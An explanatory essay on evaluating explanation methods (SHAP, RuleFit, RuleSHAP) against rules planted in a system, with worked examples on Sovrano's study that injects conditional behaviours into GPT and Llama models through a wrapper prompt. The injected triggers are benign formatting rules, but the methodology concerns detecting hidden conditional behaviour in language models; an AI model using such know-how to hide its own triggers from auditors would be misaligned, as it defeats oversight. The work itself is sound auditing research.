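# Scoring explanation methods against known rules: mean reciprocal rank, functional fidelity and the Matthews correlation

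## What is scored when the true rule is known

An explanation method takes a machine-learning model's inputs and outputs, or its internals, and returns the features or rules that supposedly drive the model's behaviour. A feature is one measured property of an input, such as a loan applicant's age. Explanation methods belong to the field of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), which exists because modern models, especially neural networks, reach their outputs through computations too large for anyone to follow. Different methods often explain the same model differently, so users need a way to tell which to trust.

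An ordinary model has no known correct explanation against which to check a method's output. Researchers can create one by planting a trigger, a condition built into the model or the software around it, so that they know the true rule. They then run the explanation method without giving it the rule and compare its output with the trigger. They can check how high the trigger ranks in the method's list, or whether the top-ranked rules apply to the same inputs as the trigger. Sovrano (2025), in *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, made both comparisons on the same triggers in five language models from the GPT and Llama families.

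### Rankings of features and lists of rules

Many explanation methods rank features. The best known is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). For a single input, SHAP gives each feature an attribution, a score for how much that feature contributed to the output. SHAP starts from the model's average output, reveals the input's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes at each step. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output. To rank features for the model as a whole, an analyst can average each feature's absolute attributions over many inputs.

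Other methods return rules. An extracted rule is an if-then condition on the features, usually with an importance score that determines its place in a list. RuleFit, introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (Friedman and Popescu, 2008), grows several hundred small decision trees and turns every path from the root of a tree to one of its nodes into a candidate rule. It then fits a weighted sum of the candidates to the outputs, with a penalty (the lasso) that sets most of the weights to exactly zero. One example rule in the paper covers people aged 18 to 33 who rent their home and are either single or living with a partner unmarried. Meeting all three conditions raises the odds of frequenting bars and night clubs. A rule "fires" on an input when all its conditions hold.

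Friedman and Popescu built RuleFit to predict outcomes from data. It becomes an explanation method for another model when the analyst fits it to that model's outputs instead of real-world outcomes, as Sovrano does. The rules are listed in order of importance, which RuleFit calculates by multiplying the size of a rule's weight by the standard deviation of its yes-or-no value. That standard deviation is largest for rules that fire on half of the inputs. Given equal weights, a rule that fires on half the inputs gets an importance about 1.7 times that of a rule that fires on a tenth of them, so a narrow rule can be exactly right and still rank below a broad one.

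### Faithfulness, plausibility and the missing answer key

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may act on reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

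People's ratings of explanations do not show whether the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They object on similar grounds to answer keys written by human annotators, which record what people think the model ought to look at. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to follow the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and would make better decisions, though the highlighted words played no part in the prediction. These objections do not apply to a planted trigger, even though a person wrote it, because it records what the experimenter built into the system.

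The usual alternative to scoring against a known rule is an indirect test. In a Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) points out that a model's decision process can't be observed directly, so every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions. A common proxy for text models is to delete the words that an explanation marks as important and measure how far the model's confidence falls. But the remaining text may be unlike anything in the training data, and confidence may fall for that reason instead. Sun also compared three ways of highlighting text. The method that links pairs of phrases did best on most criteria, but it showed a trade-off between faithfulness, as measured by this deletion test, and plausibility, as measured by agreement with human annotators.

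Another proxy measures whether the explanation reproduces the model's outputs. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, object that several explanations can do this about equally well while giving inconsistent accounts of how the model works. They cite a review that counted more than 400 evaluation metrics in 41 families, and attribute much of these metrics' unreliability to the lack of any external reference.

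The data alone cannot supply the reference, because the features that determine the correct label may differ from those the trained model uses. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues draw this distinction, which matters whenever a model learns a shortcut, such as recognising birds by the sky behind them. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), a paper on heat maps for image classifiers, describes the ground truth for real-world datasets as "fundamentally ill-defined" for this reason. It instead uses an artificial dataset of geometric shapes pasted onto crowded *Where's Waldo?* pages. The models reach about 99% accuracy on it, and the paper infers that they must be using the shapes. That inference is reasonable, but it assumes that an accurate model uses the intended features. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, identifies the same assumption behind dataset-based tests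 in general in VXAI, its catalogue of evaluation methods.

Anyone can read the logic of a few simple models, such as a linear regression or a small decision tree, and the DFKI catalogue lists tests that compare explanations with the features such a model really uses. But these models hardly need explaining, and a method that works on them may fail on a large language model. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues get closer to the difficult case by intervening on the inputs. In one of their tests, they remove a part, such as the wings, from the silhouette of an artificial bird and record how the classifier's output changes. The approach they extend also includes birds with missing parts in the training data, so that such images are not new to the model. This gives a reference value for the importance of each part, but not a rule with conditions and thresholds. A planted trigger supplies such a rule,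 provided that the model really follows it.

### Four rules for one trigger

A simplified version of one of Sovrano's triggers shows what can be scored. Sovrano asks a language model to explain topics, such as air pollution, that are connected with climate, health and gender equality. Beforehand, the same model rates every topic from 1 to 5 on eleven properties. This example uses two of them, commonality (how widespread and familiar the topic is) and positivity (how favourably texts on the web discuss it). If these were the only two features and all their combinations occurred equally often, there would be 25 equally likely types of topic.

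The planted trigger is "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3". When a topic meets it, an added instruction makes the model write a long answer of several paragraphs; otherwise the answer is short. Sovrano's original has a further instruction for more positive topics, which plays no part here. Two commonality scores and three positivity scores meet the condition, so the trigger fires on 6 of the 25 types.

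SHAP's attributions for this model can be calculated by hand. If a long answer counts as 1 and a short one as 0, the average output is 0.24. For a topic with commonality 1 and positivity 5, revealing commonality first raises the expected output from 0.24 to 0.60, because three of the five positivity scores would complete the trigger, and revealing positivity then raises it to 1. In the opposite order, the expected output rises from 0.24 to 0.40 and then to 1. Averaged over the two orders, commonality gets an attribution of 0.48 and positivity 0.28, which add up to the 0.76 difference between this output and the average. Over all 25 types, the average size of the attribution is 0.29 for commonality and 0.19 for positivity.

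That ranking puts commonality ahead of positivity but contains no thresholds. The opposite trigger, "commonality at least 4 and positivity at most 3", would produce the same two averages, although no topic satisfies both triggers. Scoring a whole rule requires a method that returns rules, so Sovrano scores SHAP only on how high it ranks the features in a trigger.

Suppose such a method returns four rules for long answers, with the most important first. The table compares each rule with the trigger.

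| Place | Rule | Condition | Types it fires on | Hits | False alarms | Misses | Correct rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | commonality at most 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 2 | C | commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 19 |
| 3 | B | commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| 4 | D | positivity at least 3 | 15 | 6 | 9 | 0 | 10 |

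The true rule is B, the trigger, and it comes third in this list. Someone reading from the top would first see A, which lacks the condition on positivity, and then C, which sets the positivity threshold one point too high. With four rules, the delay is trivial. But in Sovrano's experiments, RuleFit returned between 1,096 and 2,489 rules per language model across all the output properties studied, and a correct rule in 400th place is of little use. Mean reciprocal rank turns these positions into a score.

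Real lists can look much better than this one. Sovrano prints the top of a list that RuleSHAP, his combination of SHAP and RuleFit, extracted from GPT-4o for the length of its answers. The model's instructions were more complicated in this case but included the same length trigger. The exact trigger comes first, with an importance of about 2,006. The second rule, at about 111, is a narrower version of it, limited to topics that score exactly 2 for commonality and exactly 3 for a third property, interdisciplinarity.

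The other question about the list is whether its top rules pick out the same topics as the trigger, however they are worded. For any one rule, every topic falls under one of four headings:

- a hit, if both the rule and the trigger fire on it;
- a false alarm, if the rule fires and the trigger does not;
- a miss, if the trigger fires and the rule does not;
- a correct rejection, if neither fires.

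Rule A does fairly well on this question for a wrong rule, agreeing with the trigger on 21 of the 25 types. It includes all six types that get long answers but wrongly includes four others. Rule C ranks lower in the list but agrees on 23 types, and its only errors are the two types with a positivity of exactly 3. This kind of agreement is called functional fidelity. The Matthews correlation combines the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives into one number.

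Which question matters more depends on what the rule is for. An auditor explaining why a model gives long answers needs the right conditions, and A would lead to a report that never mentions positivity. Sovrano also uses extracted rules to decide when to correct the model, adding a corrective instruction to the prompt only for topics on which a chosen rule fires. For that purpose, the rule's wording hardly matters as long as it fires on the right topics. If A were used, four in ten corrections would go to answers that did not need them, while C would miss a third of the answers that did.

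The four counts also depend on the trigger's base rate, which is the share of inputs on which it fires, here 6 out of 25, or 24%. A rule that never fired would produce 19 correct rejections and 6 misses, so it would agree with the trigger on 76% of the types without containing any information about it. Rule D, which includes one of the trigger's two conditions and never misses, agrees on only 64%.

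The base rate depends on the collection of topics as much as on the trigger. If only a tenth of the topics scored 2 or less for commonality, with positivity spread evenly as before, the same trigger would have a base rate of 6%, and the rule that never fires would agree with it on 94% of topics. Rule A's agreement would rise from 84% to 96% without any change to A or the trigger.

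## Planting a rule and checking that the model follows it

An experimenter who plants a rule knows exactly what went into the system, whether a formula, a set of weights, a dataset or an instruction. But the answer key has to describe what the finished system does, which may be different. How different depends mainly on where the experimenter puts the rule.

### Models whose workings are known exactly

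The gap is smallest in a model that adds up visible terms. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, generated 2,000 such models at random. An example of this kind has four features and computes x₁ + e^x₄ + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁. Anyone can calculate how much each term adds to the output for a given input, and x₂ and x₃ add nothing because they do not appear in the formula.

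An explanation can't be compared with this key directly, because the methods in the study give each feature its own number, while x₄/x₁ depends on two features at once. Carmichael and Scheirer therefore group the terms and attributions that share features, and compare the totals. They also convert the units, since SHAP measures contributions relative to the average output, while LIME, another attribution method, returns the slopes of a straight-line approximation. In their 2023 results, every method became less accurate as the models gained features and interactions, and SHAP remained the most accurate.

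Even when the rule is a formula, the answer key can be disputed. For positive inputs, log(x₁x₄) equals log x₁ + log x₄, so what looks like an interaction is two separate effects. The grouping step makes this harmless here, but it would matter in a test of whether a method had found the interaction.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, set the weights of a neural network by hand. Their main network identifies which of several target colours covers the most pixels in an image. For each target colour, one group of units outputs 1 if a pixel's red value matches and 0 if it does not, and two more groups do the same for green and blue. Another unit adds the three results, subtracts 2 and replaces any negative total with 0, so it outputs 1 only when all three match. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every pixel in the coloured patches therefore matters equally and the background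 does not matter, so the correct importance of each pixel is known.

Zhang and colleagues used the same set-up to check the insertion and deletion tests that researchers use when they have no key. They built a second version of the network that behaves erratically on colours outside its design, as trained networks often do on unfamiliar images. They then ranked attribution methods in two ways: by how well each one matched the key, and by an insertion test, which adds pixels back in order of their supposed importance. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.42 for the well-behaved network and only 0.02 for the erratic one. With a deletion test, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

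Both kinds of model make the key nearly certain, but they are less realistic. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that we should not expect a method that fails on additive models to work on ordinary neural networks, which contain more interactions. Their argument does not show that a method that passes will work on ordinary networks. Zhang and colleagues interpret their own test in the same way, and acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one.

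### The rule in the data and the rule in the model

For many synthetic benchmarks, the experimenter generates data from a known rule and trains a network on it. Using that rule to score explanations assumes that an accurate network has learned the intended rule.

A model trained on data with a planted rule may have learned something else. Zhang and colleagues trained a network on images designed to have relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. An explanation method that correctly reported this would lose marks for every central object it left out. This can happen because many models can fit the same data equally well while using different information, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect.

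This can easily happen in the example of long and short answers. The trigger was rule B, "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3", and rule A was "commonality at most 2". Suppose the training data contained no topics with a commonality of at most 2 and a positivity of 1 or 2. A and B fire on the same six of the 21 remaining types of topic. A network that learned A would therefore have perfect accuracy on those 21 types, but the answer key would still list B as its rule.

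Benchmarks for graph neural networks, which take sets of linked points as input, have the same weakness. Some hide a small known pattern in an artificial graph and score explanation methods on whether they find it. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for explanations of these networks, warns that it is not always clear whether the model used the supposed ground truth. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) examined a standard pattern called the house, a square with a triangle for a roof. The trained network predicted correctly in nearly all cases when given the house, but also when given only the square or the triangle.

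That paper tries candidate patterns on the trained network, and the most compact one that works becomes the key. This is an improvement because the key now depends on the model. The key may still not match what the network uses, since a network that can work from a square alone may use the whole house when one is present.

### A useful feature that is unrelated to the label

A model can also be right to use a feature that has no relation to the label. Imagine a factory that checks packages on a belt for metal parts. Sensor A, next to the belt, reads 1 for metal or 0 for no metal, plus electrical interference of 0 or 1. Sensor B is too far away to detect the metal and reads only the interference. The four cases below are equally likely.

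| Metal part | Interference | Sensor A | Sensor B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Sensor B reads 1 for half of the packages with metal and half of those without, so alone it predicts metal no better than chance. Sensor A alone is right at most 75% of the time, because a reading of 1 can occur with or without metal, but a model that subtracts B from A is always right.

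Statisticians call B a suppressor variable because it has no association with the label but lets the model remove noise from another feature. SHAP gives B credit for this. If SHAP fills in a hidden reading without regard to the other sensor, the average attribution size is 0.5 for both sensors. If it fills in only readings that can occur together, the averages are 0.375 for A and 0.125 for B.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), Wilming and colleagues define a feature as important only if it statistically depends on the label, so they would count any credit to B as a mistake. Many popular methods did poorly by that standard on the paper's artificial data. Their later paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023), derived the result mathematically for several methods and found that using only the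 top-ranked features does not usually solve the problem. *XAI-TRIS* (2023) extended the tests to non-linear image tasks in which the known relevant features are Tetris block shapes.

This definition is strict because people who hear that a feature is important often assume that it is associated with the outcome. An engineer might wrongly conclude that sensor B can detect metal. But the model does use B, and its predictions would fail if someone unplugged it, so B belongs in a key that describes the model, though not in one that describes the data. Planted triggers are meant to test explanations of the model, so their key should contain whatever changes the model's output.

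### Sovrano's wrapper and its fourteen pairs

Sovrano puts the rule outside the network, in a small Python program, called a wrapper, that runs around the language model. The wrapper checks a topic's ratings before the model explains the topic, and sends an added instruction if the ratings meet the planted condition. He uses five models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B.

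The model here only has to follow an instruction and never has to learn the condition, so it cannot learn a shortcut in its place. The key therefore describes the wrapper and the model together, and a method that examines only the network could not find the condition.

Sovrano asked each model to generate its own topics, at least 60 for each of the 165 combinations of three subject areas, eleven properties and five scores. The properties include commonality, positivity, interdisciplinarity, conceptual density, technical complexity, controversy, clarity, negativity, neutrality, and variation by region and over time. After he removed near-duplicates, 4,180 topics remained for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 10,544 for Llama 3.1 8B, with the other models in between. Because he requested topics at every score, the base rates of his triggers may be quite different from those in the questions that users ask.

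Each answer also receives scores on seven output properties. Software measures four of them: length, sentiment, subjectivity and readability (using the Gunning fog index). The language model itself rates the other three from 1 to 5: information overload, oversimplification and framing effects (wording that steers the reader towards a favourable or unfavourable view).

Three instruction templates produce the ground-truth pairs, each of which joins one planted trigger to one output property that it should change.

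| Template | Conditions and instructions | Measured outputs | Judged outputs | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | commonality at most 4: one short sentence; otherwise several paragraphs | length | overload, oversimplification | 3 |
| Conjunctive | commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3: several paragraphs; positivity at least 4: subjective, sceptical language | length, subjectivity | overload, oversimplification, framing | 5 |
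| Non-convex | the conjunctive instructions, and for interdisciplinarity of 1, 3 or 5: convoluted language | length, subjectivity, readability | overload, oversimplification, framing | 6 |

This gives 14 pairs per model, 6 with measured outputs and 8 with judged ones. A univariate condition concerns one feature, and a conjunctive condition requires several things at once. A condition is non-convex if it has gaps. For example, interdisciplinarity scores of 1 and 3 meet the last condition, but a score of 2 does not.

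The label "non-convex" is misleading for most of the pairs with that label. According to the first version of the paper, from May 2025, the non-convex template keeps all five rules of the conjunctive template and adds one. A method could therefore recover five of the six "non-convex" rules, or 83%, without finding the only one with a gap. The group's average mostly measures whether a method can still find the old rules when the model has an extra instruction to follow. The label "conjunctive" is also loose, because the paper's stated condition for sceptical language depends only on positivity.

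The judged pairs also assume that the instruction changes the answer and that the judge notices the change. Sovrano checked the judge's scores against the measured properties. Framing scores correlated at about 0.79 with subjectivity, and overload scores at about 0.60 with length. Oversimplification scores had the weakest correlations, about 0.36 with subjectivity and 0.23 with the fog index. If a method finds no rule for oversimplification, the reason may be that the planted instruction never clearly affected that score.

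The key can also omit real effects. An instruction to write sceptically about positive topics will probably make the sentiment of the answers more negative. None of the 14 pairs covers sentiment, so a rule describing this change would be true of the system but absent from the key.

### What a correlation certificate can establish

The wrapper guarantees only that the instruction is sent, though Sovrano writes that it guarantees the presence of the planted behaviours. He offers "correlation certificates" as evidence of a link between inputs and outputs. These measure the association between a topic's rating, such as commonality, and a property of the answer, such as length.

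The measure is distance correlation. For every pair of topics, it takes the distance between their commonality scores and the distance between their answer lengths. From each distance it subtracts the average distance for each of the two topics, then adds back the overall average. The distance correlation is the square root of the correlation between the two sets of adjusted distances. It runs from 0 to 1 and, given enough data, is zero only if the two quantities are independent. This makes it suitable for a condition such as "1, 3 or 5", because the ordinary correlation between interdisciplinarity and that trigger would be exactly zero if the scores were evenly spread.

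In the univariate template, the certificate for commonality and length is 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, 0.46 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.32 for GPT-4o, 0.24 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B. For interdisciplinarity and readability, it is 0.85 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.058 for Llama 3.1 8B. All of these values are statistically significant, but with thousands of topics and millions of pairs, even a model that mostly ignored the instruction could produce a significant correlation of 0.058.

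A low value does not prove that a model failed to follow its instruction either. Suppose a model followed the univariate instruction perfectly and its answers came in just two lengths. The distance correlation would be 0.74 if commonality were spread evenly from 1 to 5, but 0.28 if only 2% of the topics scored 5. The 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B might therefore reflect a shortage of very common topics, or answers whose length varied for other reasons. The 0.058 is more worrying, because a model that followed the instruction perfectly would get 0.35 with evenly spread scores. But a collection with hardly any topics at 2 or 4 could also produce a very low value.

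Some of this ambiguity arises because the certificates use the raw ratings instead of the trigger. In the simplified example with 25 types of topic, a model that follows the rule perfectly would have a distance correlation of 0.61 between commonality and length and 0.41 between positivity and length, while the distance correlation between the trigger and length would be 1.

A certificate also cannot show which feature the trigger uses. Negativity is not part of any condition in the conjunctive template, yet it correlates with subjectivity at 0.51 to 0.64, presumably because negative topics are rarely also positive. Positivity is part of the trigger for length, but it correlates with length at only 0.19 to 0.55.

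### Testing compliance before scoring

An experimenter can tell from the wrapper whether it sent the instruction for each topic, and so can test compliance directly. For the univariate template, this can be as simple as counting sentences. Sovrano prints one answer, about the topic "Age and Gender Parity Measures", which scored 2 for commonality. The model was told to write one short sentence and wrote one sentence.

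A fuller check would go as follows, and the experimenter should finish it before running any explanation method.

1. Record the trigger's value for every input and count both groups. If only a few dozen topics fall on one side, add more topics before going on.
2. For each ground-truth pair, compare the output between the two groups. Suppose that the trigger fires on 24% of topics, and that the model gives long answers to 90% of those topics and 5% of the rest. About 15% of the long answers then come from topics outside the trigger. If the model obeyed only 30% of the time, the share would rise to about a third.
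3. Take a random sample of topics and get two answers for each, one with the instruction and one without it, whatever the topic's ratings. The difference is the effect of the instruction, separate from the model's own habits with such topics.
4. Break compliance down by the values of the features in the trigger. A model might write long answers when positivity is 4 or 5 and ignore the instruction when it is exactly 3. The system would then follow rule C from the earlier list, "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 4", and a method that ranked C first would be right about the system and wrong by the key.
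5. For judged outputs, repeat the ratings and have people, or a different model, rate a sample of the same answers.
6. Set a minimum effect in advance, and report the pairs that fall below it separately. Deciding after the scores are in would allow the experimenter to drop the pairs that a favoured method had missed.

When a network learns a trigger in training, no program enforces the condition, so the fourth step has to be stricter. The experimenter has to test every combination of met and unmet conditions, including those that are rare or missing in the training data. In the example above, only tests on topics with low commonality and low positivity could show that the network had learned A instead of B.

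### Behaviour that simple triggers do not represent

Full compliance makes the answer key accurate, but the planted behaviour is still easier to find than most natural ones. In Sovrano's study, the wrapper applies its condition to the same eleven ratings that the explanation methods receive, so the methods have every feature in the trigger, without measurement error. The cause of a natural bias might be something nobody rated, such as the language of a topic's main sources, and the methods could then find only a stand-in for it.

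The planted rules also take effect at a sharp threshold, and their effects are large enough to see in a single answer. A model's own tendencies may strengthen gradually as a feature increases, or result from many small influences that no short rule describes. Sovrano acknowledges that real biases are more complex. He also applied RuleSHAP to the models without any planted instruction and found, for example, that GPT-4o wrote longer answers about technically complicated topics. The correlation behind that rule was about 0.3, and Sovrano notes that he cannot fully verify such findings because there is no planted rule to check them against.

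## Deciding what counts as a recovered rule

Even with an accurate answer key, someone has to decide which extracted rules count as correct. In the earlier example, the trigger was rule B, "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3", which came third in a list of four. If any rule that uses one of the trigger's features counts as a match, the first match is A, in first place. If a rule must use both features, the first match is C, in second place. If the thresholds must also be right, the first match is B, in third place. The trigger can therefore be scored as first, second or third depending on the criterion, so a scorer who sees the list before setting the criterion can control the result.

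### Features, conditions and inputs

An extracted rule can use the same features as the trigger, set the same conditions on them, or select the same inputs. The table applies each criterion to the four rules.

| Place | Rule | Condition | Same features? | Same conditions? | Same inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | commonality at most 2 | one of two | one of two | no, 4 of 25 types differ |
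| 2 | C | commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 4 | yes | one of two | no, 2 of 25 types differ |
| 3 | B | commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| 4 | D | positivity at least 3 | one of two | one of two | no, 9 of 25 types differ |

"Same conditions" is the strictest criterion, because a rule with the same conditions also has the same features and selects the same inputs. A rule can meet one of the other two criteria without meeting the other. "Commonality at least 4 and positivity at most 3" uses both of the trigger's features, yet it never fires on the same topic as the trigger. Two rules can also select nearly the same topics using different features.

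Sovrano uses the strictest criterion, which he calls exact recovery. A rule counts only if it concerns the same output property as the trigger, contains the same or equivalent features, and has equivalent thresholds. A correct rule for answer length therefore does not count for the pair that links the same trigger to information overload.

According to his error analysis, most failures are near misses, in which the output property or the direction of the effect is right but at least one condition or threshold is wrong. This category is very broad because RuleSHAP produces a separate list for each output property, so every wrong rule in the list for length has the right output property. C would be a near miss, but so would a rule about regional variation that had nothing to do with the trigger.

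Near misses were most common for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had the fewest topics, and Sovrano suggests that the shortage made it harder to find the right conditions. In the simplified example, only topics with a commonality of 1 or 2 and a positivity of exactly 3 distinguish B from C. If the collection contains few of them, a method has little evidence for choosing between the two thresholds.

### Equivalent thresholds

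Two different thresholds can select the same scores. Sovrano divides every rating by 5 before passing it to the explanation methods, so scores of 1 to 5 become 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. On this scale, "positivity at least 3" means at least 0.6. The tree-based methods cut halfway between neighbouring values, so they separate 0.4 from 0.6 at 0.5 and the extracted condition is "positivity above 0.5". Only scores of 3, 4 and 5 meet it, as in the trigger.

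"Commonality at most 2" becomes "commonality at most 0.5" for the same reason. The whole trigger is then "commonality at most 0.5 and positivity above 0.5", which is how the top rule in the GPT-4o list reads.

A program that compared 0.6 with 0.5 would reject this correct rule. A program that compared midpoints but ignored the direction of each inequality would accept "commonality at most 0.5 and positivity at most 0.5", which never fires on the same topic as the trigger. Listing the scores that meet each condition and comparing the lists is safer, and it also handles rounding. For example, one of Sovrano's rules for Llama 3.1 8B requires negativity above 0.89, although the midpoint between scores of 4 and 5 is 0.9. Only a score of 5 exceeds either number, so the lists match.

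The comparison is harder when some scores are missing from the data. If no topic had a positivity of 3, a tree would cut halfway between 0.4 and 0.8, at 0.6. The resulting rule, "positivity above 0.6", would fire on the same topics as the trigger but would exclude any future topic with a score of 3. The scorer has to decide whether thresholds must agree on every possible score or only on those in the data.

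A feature such as income has so many possible values that an extracted threshold will almost never equal the planted one. The scorer therefore needs a tolerance, best expressed as the maximum share of inputs that may fall between the two thresholds, because a difference of $1,000 matters more where many applicants have incomes in that range.

### Missing and additional conditions

A conjunction raises the question of partial credit. Giving half a mark for each correct condition would give A, C and D the same score, although they differ from the trigger on 4, 2 and 9 types of topic respectively. Giving half a mark for each correct feature would separate C from the others, but would give C full marks despite its wrong threshold.

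When Sovrano scores SHAP's ranking of features, he gives credit for any feature that belongs to the trigger. If SHAP ranked commonality first and positivity last among the eleven features, it would get full marks, though nobody reading the ranking would suspect that positivity mattered. If the scorer required both features, the match would be complete only at eleventh place.

Giving credit for any relevant feature also makes conjunctions easier to match by luck. If the eleven features were in random order, one of the trigger's two features would come first 18% of the time, compared with 9% for a trigger with only one feature. Both features would take the first two places only 1.8% of the time. For these reasons, SHAP's scores in the study are not comparable with those of the rule-extraction methods, which have to find every feature and its threshold.

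A rule can also have too many conditions. Sovrano requires an extracted rule to contain the trigger's features, but this wording leaves open whether it may contain others. The second rule in the GPT-4o list adds a condition on interdisciplinarity and narrows the one on commonality, so it would fire on only a tenth of the trigger's topics if all scores were equally common. This ambiguity did not affect that list, because the exact trigger came first, but it would matter in a list with only the narrower version.

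The decision tree results suggest that Sovrano did not count rules with extra conditions. His baselines included single large trees, which recovered none of the triggers. A large tree adds many conditions along each path, so some paths would probably contain a whole trigger and several other conditions. If such rules counted, the trees should have scored above zero. This is weak evidence, though, because the paths may have had wrong thresholds or ranked too low.

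In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) deal explicitly with extra conditions. They study systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model along with the user's question. In one of their examples, the answer contradicts the clinical evidence whenever documents 2 and 4 are both present, so it also does whenever documents 2, 4 and 5 are present. They treat both rules as valid but call only the shorter one minimal.

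A scorer who accepts rules narrower than the planted trigger should require each rule to cover a minimum share of the trigger's inputs. Otherwise, a rule that fires on a single topic could count as recovering the trigger.

### Triggers that no single rule can express

The trigger for convoluted language, an interdisciplinarity score of 1, 3 or 5, is harder to match. Each condition in an extracted rule sets an upper or lower limit, and all the conditions must hold at once, so a rule can select only an unbroken range of scores. A range that includes 1 and 5 must also include 2 and 4. If the scores are equally common, no range agrees with the trigger on more than three of the five scores, and a rule that always fires also agrees on three.

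The scorer could accept a fragment, such as "interdisciplinarity exactly 3", but then a rule that covers a third of the trigger's topics would get full marks. If the scorer instead required the whole trigger in one rule, every method of this kind would score zero on the pair, however good it was.

Sovrano's results show that he must have accepted a partial match for the "1, 3 or 5" trigger. For GPT-4o, RuleSHAP gets a perfect score on the six pairs with measured outputs, so a matching rule ranked first for all six. One of those pairs links this trigger to readability. No single rule can express the trigger, so the matching rule must have left out some of the trigger's scores or included others. Yet the error analysis counts a wrong threshold as a failure, so the criterion seems to have been looser for this trigger than for the others.

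The first version of the paper describes exact matching as a measure that can underestimate a method's faithfulness but never overestimate it. Once fragments of a rule also count as matches, the measure can overestimate faithfulness too.

It would be fairer to count the trigger as recovered when a group of rules together selects 1, 3 and 5. If "exactly 1", "exactly 3" and "exactly 5" ranked 1st, 4th and 9th, the trigger would be fully recovered at rank 9. Sovrano's other score also allows for triggers split across several rules, because it combines the top rules and compares the inputs they select with those the trigger selects.

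RuleFit and RuleSHAP can split B into several rules because they add weighted rules together. For example, A with a weight of +1 and "commonality at most 2 and positivity at most 2" with a weight of −1 have the same combined effect as B. The first rule predicts a long answer for every uncommon topic, and the second cancels this prediction when positivity is low. Together they reproduce the trigger on all 25 types, but neither rule matches it alone.

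This should be rare, because the lasso penalises the total size of the weights and so would normally select B alone if B were among the candidate rules. But when exact recovery fails, it is worth checking whether the rules work in combination before concluding that the method missed the trigger.

### Correlated features and reversed effects

Topics with high positivity usually have low negativity, so a method may return "commonality at most 2 and negativity at most 3" instead of B. If 1,000 topics were spread evenly over the 25 types, and "negativity at most 3" and "positivity at least 3" agreed for 95% of the 400 uncommon topics, the rule with negativity would misclassify only 20 topics. C, which uses the right features, would misclassify 80.

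The rule with negativity would therefore work well for deciding which of these topics need a corrective instruction, but it misdescribes the mechanism, because the wrapper reads the positivity rating. Changing the positivity rating by hand would change the instruction, while changing the negativity rating would not. The rule could also fail on new topics, such as nuclear power, that people write about both very favourably and very unfavourably.

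Sovrano's criterion allows for equivalent features. Anyone who does the same should list the equivalent features before running a method, or they may be tempted to declare two features equivalent whenever a favoured method picks the wrong one. If the analyst groups correlated features before calculating SHAP values, an option Sovrano mentions, the answer key should use the same groups.

A rule can also have the right conditions and the wrong effect. Sovrano's lists give a direction for each rule, but his three requirements for a match do not include direction. Under these requirements, "commonality at most 2 and positivity at least 3" would count as a match even if it were listed as a rule for shorter answers, when the planted instruction makes them longer. This could happen because each weight shows what a rule adds to the others. If overlapping rules predict answers that are too long, this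 rule may get a negative weight to correct them.

Two rules with opposite directions can describe the same behaviour. In the univariate template, "commonality at most 4 leads to shorter answers" and "commonality of 5 leads to longer answers" are equivalent, so both should count as recovering the rule. B has no such counterpart, because its opposite, "commonality at least 3 or positivity at most 2", is two rules.

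The answer key also has to give the expected direction for every pair, which is not always obvious. In the first version, Sovrano expects convoluted language to increase the risk of both information overload and oversimplification. But a judge could reasonably rate a convoluted answer as less oversimplified. If the key gave no direction, a rule in either direction would count as a success.

### True rules that are missing from the key

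Exact recovery searches the list for each planted trigger. Another approach compares the whole list with the whole key. Precision is the share of extracted rules that are in the key, and recall is the share of rules in the key that the method extracted. For the four-rule list, with B as the only rule in the key, recall is 100% and precision is 25%, regardless of the list's order.

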